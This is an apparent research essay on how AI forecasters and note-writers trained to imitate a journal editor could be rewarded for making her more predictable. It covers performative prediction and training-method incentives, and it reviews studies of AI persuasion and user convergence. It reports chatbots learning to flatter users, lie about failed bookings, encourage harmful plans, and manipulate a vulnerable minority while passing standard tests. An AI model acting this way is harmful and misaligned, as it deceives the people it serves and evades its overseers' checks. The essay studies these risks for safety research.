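| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

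The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, but ends up with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120. Pettigrew therefore takes a weighted average of the present and future selves' values. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 to the unhappy parent. Staying child-free wouldn't change the person's values and is worth 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the happy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. That nudge passes Pettigrew's test, provided the person's weighted values also favour it afterwards.

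This is less reassuring when whoever does the nudging can also shape how pleased the later self will be. The happy parent's later self values parenthood so highly that adopting comes out ahead once that self's weight exceeds 1/30. If the notes left the editor equally pleased with counting experiments, they would pass the test too. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but an editor who takes shortcuts hardly has abhorrent values.

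Pettigrew also admits that people's weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set any. Suppose someone has set none, but would have set them against a change if asked. Pettigrew thinks a government shouldn't nudge that person into the change, even if they would endorse it later, because governments shouldn't shape their citizens' ends. The same may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. By this reasoning, advice that is harmless from a colleague might be objectionable from a system that writes notes for every journal in a field.

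### Four tests on two editors

If asked in advance which influences she would endorse, the editor would probably get both cases right, but only because the new test serves standards she already has. If she had always dismissed replication studies, which repeat earlier experiments, she might reject in advance notes whose good arguments would have changed her mind.

One possible test is whether the person endorses the influence afterward. An editor who learned from the notes is glad of them, but one who was worn down by them may be glad too, because she now finishes by lunchtime. She might change her mind if she had time to reflect and a list of the flawed proofs she had let through, but she may not if she has come to care more about speed than about proofs.

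*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a related standard to classify conversations with AI. One criterion is whether the AI changed a user's judgements in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". For the editor, that could mean her values before or after the notes. Another is whether the user adopted a confident moral verdict without critical engagement. This may be easier to apply, because the journal could check whether the editor can explain her new rule and say when it would fail.

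**Disclosure.** According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, though they disagree about how to identify it in practice. The journal could warn the editor that the system scores better when she becomes more predictable. This might protect her from flattery. It would help much less if the volume of notes wore her down, because she could know exactly what was happening and still be tired. A test based on disclosure would also count against a good habit she picked up from the notes without noticing.

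*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and human autonomy. By this definition, open and honest teaching isn't manipulation, but neither is wearing someone down by accident. A simpler rule against any intent to influence could get both editors wrong. It would forbid teaching one editor the test if the system did so to make her predictable, and it would allow wearing the other down if that happened only because the system writes long notes.

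Carroll and colleagues count accidental influence as influence for this reason. In their example, a system rewarded only for behaving randomly has no aim concerning people, but its random actions may still change them. Intent may matter when deciding whom to blame, but the editor's decisions are just as poor if nobody meant to wear her down.

The tests work better together. A note is hard to object to if the editor knows where it came from, can check its reasoning, and would approve of its effect before and after reading it. These conditions would still block some good changes, including the one about replication studies. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, because people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

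### What a baseline is for

The journal can stop rewarding the system for changing its editor without settling any of this. Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing a person if the person's states of mind develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Designers must be able to specify what doing nothing means, but the person left alone doesn't have to be wiser or more authentic.

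Choosing a baseline can be difficult. Researchers studying how social media algorithms amplify content have compared them with chronological feeds, other recommendation algorithms, random recommendations and no platform at all. The editor's baseline might similarly be no notes, neutral notes or notes from a colleague.

However, the choice of baseline matters less than it might seem for removing an incentive. Suppose the journal gets the baseline wrong and scores forecasts against an editor who accepts 70% of borderline papers, when she would have accepted 60% without notes. The system does best by forecasting 0.7, and its average score is −0.611 whatever the notes do to her, so it gains nothing by flattering her, teaching her or wearing her down. As with an error in a snapshot, the mistake makes the forecasts slightly less accurate but doesn't bring the incentive back. The baseline doesn't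 have to be the editor's true self, but it has to be something the system can't affect, as with the default values in path-specific objectives.

This seems a good answer to the claim that target corruption has no meaning without a theory of legitimate change. The journal can check whether the system gains by changing the editor, and remove that gain, without deciding which changes are bad. But the journal can't use a baseline to choose which notes to send, because a baseline removes the reward for teaching her along with the reward for wearing her down. Someone at the journal still has to decide which changes in her to welcome, both when approving the notes and whenever the snapshot is refreshed.

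## Which training methods reward changing the person

When a journal scores a system's forecasts against its editor's real decisions, a system that can make her more predictable can raise its score by doing so. Whether it learns to do this depends on how the journal trains it. People who disagree about whether an imitator will learn to change the editor often have different training methods in mind.

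### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that some published forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tell this history in their survey *Performative Prediction*, named after the 2020 paper in which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning.

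Ordinary training looks for the settings that give the lowest average loss on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ for its loss on one case, and D(θ) for the cases that arise when people use the model. For the journal, Z is a paper together with the editor's decision, and the loss is the negative log score. Because θ appears twice, a model can lower its average loss by learning or, as described earlier, by steering. This gives two meanings of "best":

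- A model is **performatively stable** if no other settings would do better on the data that this model causes.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other settings would do better on the data that those other settings would cause.

Suppose, as in Chan's model, that the editor sees each forecast and her acceptance rate moves halfway from 60% towards it.

| Forecast | Papers she then accepts | Average score | Best forecast for those decisions |
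|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | −0.673 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 65% | −0.653 | 0.65 |
| 0.82 | 71% | −0.638 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 77.5% | −0.714 | 0.775 |

The stable forecast is 0.60, because no other forecast would score better on the decisions that 0.60 leads to. The optimal forecast is the 0.82 found earlier, because the system gains more from her being more predictable than it loses from the error.

A stable forecast can still change the editor's behavior. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the editor's acceptance rate similarly equals 0.6 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5, the stable forecast is 0.625, and she accepts 62.5% of papers. Under the squared error Perdomo and colleagues use, the optimal forecast is about 0.667, and she accepts about 63.3%.

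The notes make a bigger difference. If flattery can raise her acceptance rate to 95%, a system that sends no notes and forecasts 0.6 is stable, and so is one that flatters her and forecasts 0.95. In each case, her recorded decisions give no reason to change the forecast or the notes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason, and add that data collected under one model generally don't show how another model would perform once people used it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

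### The part of the slope that ordinary training leaves out

Most training works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's settings in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. To see what this does to the editor, let q be the forecast she sees and p her acceptance rate. The slope of the average score is:

[p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)] + p′ × ln(q/(1 − q))

The part in square brackets is the benefit of fitting the forecast to her decisions. The rest is the benefit of changing her decisions, where p′ is how much her rate moves per unit change in the forecast (here 0.5).

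At a forecast of 0.6, the fitting part is 0 and the influence part is 0.5 × ln 1.5, or about 0.20, so the full slope points upwards, towards 0.82. But ordinary training leaves the forecast at 0.6 because it calculates only the fitting part. The training program receives each decision as a recorded yes or no, and works out how the loss would change if the forecast had been different and the record the same.

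Retraining also brings a forecast that starts elsewhere back toward 0.6. If the system starts with a forecast of 0.82 and retrains on the resulting decisions, the forecast moves to 0.71, then to about 0.66 and 0.63, halving its distance from 0.6 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable point if the loss is curved and smooth enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared error in this example, "weakly enough" means that her rate moves by less than the forecast does.

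Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. If an editor rejected every paper with a forecast of 0.5 or more and accepted the rest, the system's forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also prove, under similar conditions, that stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak, so a system has little to gain from changing a person who is hard to influence.

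The same reasoning applies to notes. A note affects the score only through the editor's decision, so if training treats that decision as fixed, the slope of the score with respect to the note is exactly zero. Ordinary training therefore doesn't encourage the system to flatter her. This extends part of Cohen and Hutter's case for imitators from finished records to an editor who reads the output, as long as the journal trains only by gradient descent on her recorded decisions. Such training also doesn't discourage flattery that arises for some other reason.

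Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discussed a similar question about iterated amplification, a proposal by Christiano in which a person answers hard questions with help from a system, and the system learns to give the same answers by itself. If X is the system and H the person, training aims for:

X = Amplify_H(X)

The X on the right is the help the person receives, like the notes. Garrabrant argued that a process searching directly for an X that satisfied the equation would have an incentive to manipulate the person. Iterated amplification adjusts only the X on the left to match whatever the right-hand side produces. Garrabrant thought that many rounds of this might bring back some pressure to manipulate the person through the X on the right, though probably much less. Garrabrant was also confused about how chasing a moving target differs from searching for a fixed point.

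*scott and rohin doublecrux on ai with human models* (2021) announced a public discussion between Garrabrant and Shah. According to the announcement, Garrabrant had argued in 2019 that safe AI might have to avoid models of humans altogether, and Shah had disagreed with parts of this. Shah thought that an incentive doesn't matter in practice if training never activates it, but was less sure of this when real people are involved. They largely agreed that a system that can predict people in many situations has learned much of what it would need to manipulate them.

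### Reinforcement learning and the length of an episode

Reinforcement learning includes the part of the slope that ordinary training leaves out. The system learns by trying different notes, and the reward already reflects the editor's response, so nobody has to calculate it. Some of the methods Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe for finding a performatively optimal model similarly deploy slightly different models and move towards whichever does better.

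If a flattering note takes effect immediately, an episode of one paper is long enough to include that effect, and training credits the note with the whole gain of 0.474.

Slow persuasion is harder for training to detect. In the earlier example, each note closed 2% of the gap between the editor's acceptance rate and 95%. The first note raises her rate by 0.7 percentage points and the best possible score on that paper by about 0.003. Chance makes scores vary by about 0.2 from paper to paper, so detecting the effect would take thousands of papers. But if an episode covers 100 papers, a system that sends a note with every paper and adjusts its forecasts as she changes raises its total score by nearly 20, while chance typically moves the total by between 5 and 6. A few episodes would reveal the difference.

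A journal could create the same pressure without calling it reinforcement learning. Suppose it retrains its note-writer every month to imitate only the notes that preceded a correct forecast. The system always predicts acceptance, and 10% of its notes are flattering at first. Flattery affects the editor immediately, but the effect doesn't last. The editor accepts 95% of papers with flattering notes and 60% of the others, so the journal keeps those shares of the notes. Flattering notes then make up 15% of the next month's output, 53% after five rounds and 92% after ten. Each round is ordinary training on a finished record, but choosing which records to keep rewards influence.

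### Selection across episodes

All this can still happen even if a designer judges each output only on its own paper and makes sure that its note can't affect that paper. In the discussion under Dai's post on counterfactual oracles, a commenter called Ofer described a learning rule that fails in this way. At the end of each episode, the rule replaces the system with a random new one if it missed its goal, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

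Suppose each note affects only the editor's next decision, and the goal is to predict the present one. The system always predicts acceptance, and is right 60% of the time with an uninfluenced editor and 95% of the time after a flattering note. If half of all random new systems flatter, flatterers will handle about 85% of papers, because they last much longer before the rule replaces them. No episode rewards a note for its own effect, but flatterers survive because their earlier notes make their current predictions more accurate.

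Dai suggested that gradient descent wouldn't do this, because the gradient for a single episode points away from parameters that worsen the current loss to improve later ones. Ofer accepted this but thought the argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-performing systems and make variations on them. Another participant proposed testing whether a learning algorithm makes systems with a given property more likely to appear. A system that helps its own future scores is clearly more likely to last under the evolutionary algorithms Ofer described. For the usual reinforcement learning algorithms, nobody in the discussion found an obvious mechanism that would favour such a system across episodes.

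Dai's argument protects the editor less than it seems to, because it only covers influence that raises the loss in the present episode, such as a forecast that is too high. A flattering note doesn't make today's forecast less accurate, so gradient descent does not push the model to remove it.

A reinforcement learner usually values later steps within an episode. A commenter also argued that if its actions can affect the next episode, it may naturally generalise to valuing what happens after the current one ends, even without any reward for doing so. Dai replied that, at least for a forecaster trained by gradient descent, training should gradually remove such foresight if it harms the current score. This seems right for forecasts, but again gives no protection against notes that don't lower the current score.

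Selection can also favour influence when designers choose between finished systems. Suppose the editor accepts 95% of papers whenever she sees a forecast of at least 0.8, and 60% otherwise. A system that starts at 0.7 will retrain to 0.6 and stay there, even though a forecast of 0.95 would also be stable and would score far better. Suppose the journal then trains 20 copies from different starting points, each with its own editor, and keeps the one with the best average score. If any copies started above 0.8, the journal will keep one of them. By comparing scores, the journal selects for a more predictable editor, even though retraining each copy does not.

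### Experiments that rewarded accuracy

Krueger and colleagues built small tests of this idea in 2020. They used population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers. Both average 0, so predicting 0 for each would be best if the predictions didn't affect the numbers. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number and removes the error caused by the second number's variance. If that variance is above 0.25, the learner can lower its total error by making one bad prediction at every step.

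The reward was predictive accuracy, and a learner could raise it by changing what it had to predict. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never did this. Those trained with population-based training often did, especially in large populations, although the measure of success was the same. Such a change is target corruption on a small scale, with a random number in place of a person.

Another of their tests used payoffs from a game instead of accuracy. A learner that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point in the next round, so a learner that maximizes only its present reward should never cooperate. Population-based training again led to cooperation. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also led to cooperation in three of five runs, even with no selection among learners and all weight on the present reward.

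Krueger and colleagues explain that the learner mostly repeated its previous action. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the round before and received a reward of 0. When it defected, it had usually defected in the round before and received −½. The learner credited its current action with the benefit of the previous one. A note-writer could make the same mistake. After weeks of flattery the editor is already predictable, so days with flattering notes have good scores even if that day's note has no effect.

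Krueger and colleagues' third experiment simulated a news service. A small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click, and its prediction decided which article appeared at the top. Seeing a topic made users more interested in it, and how often they returned depended on how much the top article interested them. The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training of 20 learners, selected on accuracy every ten steps, and ran each version 20 times.

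Selection made the predictions more accurate and also changed the users more. Their interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster, typically leaving a single type after a few hundred steps. The change in the mix suggests that a system trained to imitate the editors it serves could raise its average score by driving away the unpredictable ones, even if it never changed anyone's mind.

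Greater accuracy could itself have caused more drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Selected learners caused more drift than the others when accuracy was above 60% but less when it was below, perhaps because only fairly good predictors could find and use their influence. The swapping method, which moves learners between copies of the environment, nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news service.

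These results are good evidence that the training method can determine whether a system uses influence when the score stays the same. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Krueger and colleagues built the influence into each environment, and a random number or a simulated reader is much easier to influence than an experienced editor.

### Experiments that rewarded approval or persuasion

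Larger experiments have used language models, but with different rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, collected ratings of its conversations, and trained it to produce more of what the simulated users liked. They then repeated the process with the new version. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

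The reward was approval, so a chatbot gained nothing merely by making a user predictable. The four settings also differ in how much the chatbot had to change the user:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | How it got better ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage harmful plans | It told users what they already wanted to hear |
| Politics | Agree with extreme opinions | The same |
| Booking a ticket | Say that a failed booking had succeeded | It gave users a false belief |
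| Advice on a risky choice | Leave out the drawbacks | It changed what users did, and so how they felt afterwards |

The advice setting is the closest to target corruption. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation made those who went ahead enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to push more of them into going ahead, so it was changing users to get a better score from them later in a two-turn conversation. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and it depends on the simulated users reacting as instructed.

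In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model.

A publisher that looked only at average scores would probably miss the same thing. If a system served 50 editors and could flatter only one of them into accepting 95% of borderline papers, its average score would rise from −0.673 to about −0.664, even though that editor's judgement had changed completely.

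Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model removed conversations it rated harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but learned to talk users out of booking. A filter on the editor's notes could similarly remove obvious praise while the system learns subtler ways to persuade her.

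Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, because theory predicts more manipulation when training optimizes over more steps. Training was so unstable that they saw no significant increase in harm, so the prediction remains untested for language models. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. They got similar results in early experiments with a variant of expert iteration, which resembles the monthly filtering of notes described above.

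*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to change the opinions of one with 8 billion. The smaller model became significantly more persuasive, partly by including more information, but remained less persuasive than the leading models of the time. Because the training rewarded persuasion directly, the result is evidence about ability, not about a hidden incentive. It does suggest that if persuasion improved a model's prediction score, reinforcement learning could teach even a fairly small model to persuade.

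### Systems that predict their own users

Some recent systems learn to predict particular users or users in general. Whether their training rewards influencing those users depends on what else it includes. *AlignUSER* (2026) trains simulated shoppers and viewers for testing recommender systems. The model uses recorded interactions to learn which page will follow each action and to compare human actions with alternatives. At this stage it is rewarded for predicting accurately, but the people have already acted, so it can't make them easier to predict.

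*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closer to the journal's system, because its assistant both writes to a user and predicts the reply. Before answering, the assistant can write several drafts and predict the user's response to each, but it shows the user only one. After the conversation ends, the researchers ask the simulated user how they would have replied to the other drafts. The assistant then learns to give high probability to all of these replies, which amounts to training on a log score.

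Under this loss, each reply is a fixed target, so the assistant learns to predict the reply to a given draft but has no reason to prefer drafts with predictable replies. If a designer also rewarded the assistant for choosing drafts whose replies it predicted accurately, it could do well by writing something so bland that the user always answered "fine", or by training the user over many conversations to stop asking for corrections.

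## Whether people who use AI become easier to predict

Even training that rewards changing the editor achieves nothing unless she becomes more predictable. Stuart Russell thinks something like this is already happening to people who use social media. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that the best strategy for an algorithm rewarded for clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they like. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so making users more extreme would increase the algorithm's reward.

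The passage describes an incentive but gives no measurements of anyone's predictability. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asked forum readers for such measurements. zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would make people more predictable, but doubted that current ones did, because this seemed hard and the system would gain far more by showing people things they already wanted to click on.

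The replies contained little evidence. Some gave anecdotes about people whom news channels had made more extreme. Another reply pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which suggests some planning ahead but doesn't show what happened to users. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, in which the algorithm shows people extreme content because they click on it, and they become more extreme as a side effect. To tell the two explanations apart, the commenter suggested letting an algorithm choose between an item that gets more clicks now and one that gets fewer but polarises the people who click.

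Russell's argument applies better to systems trained to imitate people than to ones trained to maximize clicks. A user who predictably ignores everything gives a click-maximizing algorithm no reward, but a system scored on predicting that user would do very well.

### Three findings that don't imply each other

Studies since then have found that AI can shift what people think or do, and that people who use it can become more like each other. Neither result means that any one person has become more predictable, which is what raises an imitation score. At the journal, the first two changes could even lower the score:

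| What happens | Example | Best average score before | Best average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor's decisions shift | She accepted 30% of borderline papers and now accepts 43% | −0.611 | −0.683 |
| Two editors become alike | One accepted 30% and the other 90%, and now both accept 60% | −0.468 | −0.673 |
| An editor becomes more predictable | She accepted 60% and now accepts 95% | −0.673 | −0.199 |

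When the two editors become alike, a system that had modeled them individually scores worse. A system that could not distinguish between them would have scored −0.673 all along.

### Shifts in choices and opinions

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a model that predicts people's choices can also help to steer them. They trained a neural network to predict choices, using records of 484 people playing a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to manipulate that network, and tested the adversary on 157 new people.

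In the game, players repeatedly chose left or right and sometimes got a reward. The adversary decided beforehand which side would give a reward on each turn, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side. It aimed to make people prefer one side. It placed that side's rewards on turns when the player was likely to choose it, and the other side's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to find them. People chose the favoured side 70% of the time.

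If people would have split their choices evenly without the adversary, a forecaster who knew the favoured side could improve its average log score from −0.693 to −0.611. Equal rewards suggest an even split, but the split was not measured in people who played without the adversary. The adversary was also rewarded for steering choices, not for predicting them.

Another of their experiments probably made people slightly less predictable. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. By changing only the order of the symbols, an adversary raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 turns. A forecaster who gave every turn the same chance of a mistake could have achieved an average score of −0.125 with a random order, but only −0.146 with the adversary's.

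AI can also shift people's judgements without being trained to. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "sad" 65% of the time.

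Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces, each time giving their own answer before seeing the network's. Their own "sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

By the last block, a forecaster who ignored the faces could have averaged a log score of −0.667 instead of −0.693. Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether a forecaster who could see the faces would have predicted the answers better than before.

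In another experiment, people estimated what share of a set of moving dots was going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A system that knew the right answers could presumably then predict their estimates better, so they seem to have become slightly more predictable by learning. People said that a biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, though the two effects were equally large. People may therefore misjudge how much an AI has changed them.

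The largest shifts come from systems instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters. Its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length, so limiting the length of the editor's notes might make them less persuasive.

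After talking to AI, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it. This large effect made the group much harder to predict. They had all been on one side before the conversation, but afterwards a guess about someone's side would be right only about half the time.

Opinions may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations changed both, but those that changed opinions most weren't generally the ones that changed behaviour most. The journal would need to look at the editor's decisions as well as ask about her standards.

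### People becoming more alike

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises three controlled studies of people working with language models. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less varied. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), this happens even when people use models from different companies.

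Such studies compare finished texts, some of whose words or ideas came from the model, so the writers themselves may not have changed. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, the abstracts of researchers who adopted GPT moved towards GPT's style, while other researchers' abstracts did not. This could happen if the adopters simply pasted in GPT's suggestions.

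It is harder to tell whether whole communities are converging. Researchers often convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and calculate how closely the vectors point in the same direction. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier result, based on 6.06 million Reddit comments, that conservatives' comments had become more alike after ChatGPT's release. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and still got 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they controlled for length properly, the difference disappeared. The two camps had converged between 2019 and 2022, but stopped converging before ChatGPT came out.

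A community's writing can also change because new people join. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) found that newcomers wrote 73% of the comments in the conservative forum after December 2022, and that their comments were slightly more alike than those of longer-standing members. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) offers evidence of convergence that doesn't rely on this kind of similarity score. It found that the complexity of research papers and Reddit posts varied less after ChatGPT's release. But it too compares texts across a population and doesn't track how predictable individual writers are.

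*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which training a recommender a single time made users slightly more alike for a while, and retraining it repeatedly on their behaviour made them more alike with every round. *T-RECS* (2021) reproduced the pattern. In a later study with the same simulation, recommendations could increase the variety of what each person bought while reducing the variety across everyone. People who each buy more kinds of things might well be harder to predict, even if they all buy the same kinds.

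Audits that use automated test accounts can show what a platform recommends, but they can't settle Russell's claim because the accounts have no preferences to change. Researchers would need records of real people's behaviour.

AI can also make it harder to tell people apart. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) had a language model rewrite research abstracts and found that this weakened the traces of the authors' native languages. A system that used such traces to imitate particular authors would have less information to use.

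### One person's predictability

The most direct measurement for writing comes from Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*. They had 109 people each caption 12 pictures on a phone keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, never showed any for another four, and showed them for the other four only when its confidence in them was high. They counted a word as predictable if it was among the keyboard's top three predictions before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard displayed them.

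With suggestions always on, 61% of the words were predictable, compared with 55% when they were off. Captions also had about one fewer unpredictable word. For example, someone might write "man" instead of "hitter" because "man" was on the screen. This is a real change in predictability, measured on the same people by the same model that made the suggestions. But it shows only what people do while the suggestions are visible. Counterfactual evaluation would remove this effect, because people can't be influenced by a suggestion they don't see.

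Text also becomes easier to predict when AI revises it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured how well GPT-2, a small older language model, could predict personal stories before and after newer models rewrote them. GPT-5.4's rewrites reduced perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, from 22.8 to 17.7, which improves the log score by roughly 0.25 for each word or part of a word. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced it less, to 20.7 and 21.8. The writers themselves hadn't necessarily changed. But if the journal trained a system to imitate an editor's letters, and AI had polished those letters, the system could score well partly by imitating the AI.

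An AI can also influence people's word choice after they stop using it. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time.

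The researchers chose at random which synonym each person would see, so only a forecaster who knew the choice could use this effect to predict what that person would say. How predictable someone is therefore depends partly on who is predicting. A system that wrote the editor's notes would have their contents and might predict her better than an outside auditor could.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested what happens when people believe that an AI has predicted their choice. Participants could take Box B alone or both boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were already fixed when people chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. No AI actually made any predictions.

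People were harder to predict, as a group, when they were told that an AI had predicted their choice. In that group, 45.0% left the extra dollar behind, compared with 15.3% of those told that a random generator had filled Box B. Without knowing anything else about the participants, the best forecaster could average a log score of −0.428 for the random-generator group and only −0.688 for the AI group.

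Another of their experiments at first seems to support Russell directly. In each of five rounds, 201 people made a choice and then learned what the supposed AI had predicted. Its prediction never changed, but people changed their choices, which raised its accuracy from 50.7% to 59.2%. A forecaster who assigned those probabilities to the AI's predictions being correct would have improved their average log score from −0.693 to −0.676.

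However, accuracy rose only among people for whom the AI kept predicting they would take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they had a good reason to start taking both. Every participant played with the supposed AI, so the experiment can't show how much people would have changed from playing five rounds without it. It does show that a fixed forecast can become more accurate because people adapt to it.

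### How long the effects last

Carry-over depends on what remains after the system's output is gone. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after their conversations and found that most of the effect had disappeared. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that about two fifths of a conversation's effect on opinions remained after one month.

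Similarity between people may last longer. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 31 students ChatGPT for five days of creative tasks, while 30 others worked without it. A month later, when neither group used ChatGPT, the first group was no more creative than the second, but its ideas were still more alike. This is weak evidence because the study had 61 students, and Liu and Shu's findings suggest checking whether the two groups' ideas also differed in length.

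| Effect | During or just after exposure | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on political opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders' effect in the same study | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to detect |
| AI's effect on charitable giving in the same study | 21 pence more out of £1 | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Use of a chatbot's word, compared with its synonym (Yakura and colleagues) | 61% against 17% | 58% against 23% after three minutes |
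| Similarity of ideas, ChatGPT users against others (Liu and colleagues) | Higher among users | 0.39 against 0.33 after about a month |

Changes in opinion don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If two fifths of the effect remained after each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. The studies used different models, and the later estimate is uncertain (its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points), but even the low end is far above 0.01% of the original effect. Part of the change may therefore be long-lasting. An editor who reads notes every day could accumulate these lasting changes, and a break of a few months wouldn't remove them.

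Repeated use might also make people more open to influence. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to AI models for five days and became more willing to accept the models' advice. Those whose model remembered earlier conversations may have accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than a control group did, but not more of its impossible ones.

AI's effects on how people speak can also reverse. Yakura and colleagues studied unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve", a word ChatGPT favoured, rose to about 44% above the expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to 15% below the expected level, around the time people came to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. A system that had learned people's vocabulary at the peak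 would have kept predicting "delve" too often.

### How to measure it

None of these studies compared how predictable the same people were before and after a period of using AI, with a similar group who hadn't used it. zdgroff proposed part of such an experiment in 2021, which was to expose one group to a recommender system and not another, then put both in the same environment and see which was more predictable. At a group of journals, a fuller version might work like this:

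1. Every editor decides on 200 borderline papers without AI. A forecasting system that can read the papers learns from half of each editor's decisions and forecasts the other half.
2. A random draw assigns half the editors to receive AI notes for several months.
3. The notes stop, and all the editors decide on another 200 similar papers. They do this again six months later.
4. Each time, a new copy of the forecasting system learns from half of the new decisions and forecasts the rest.

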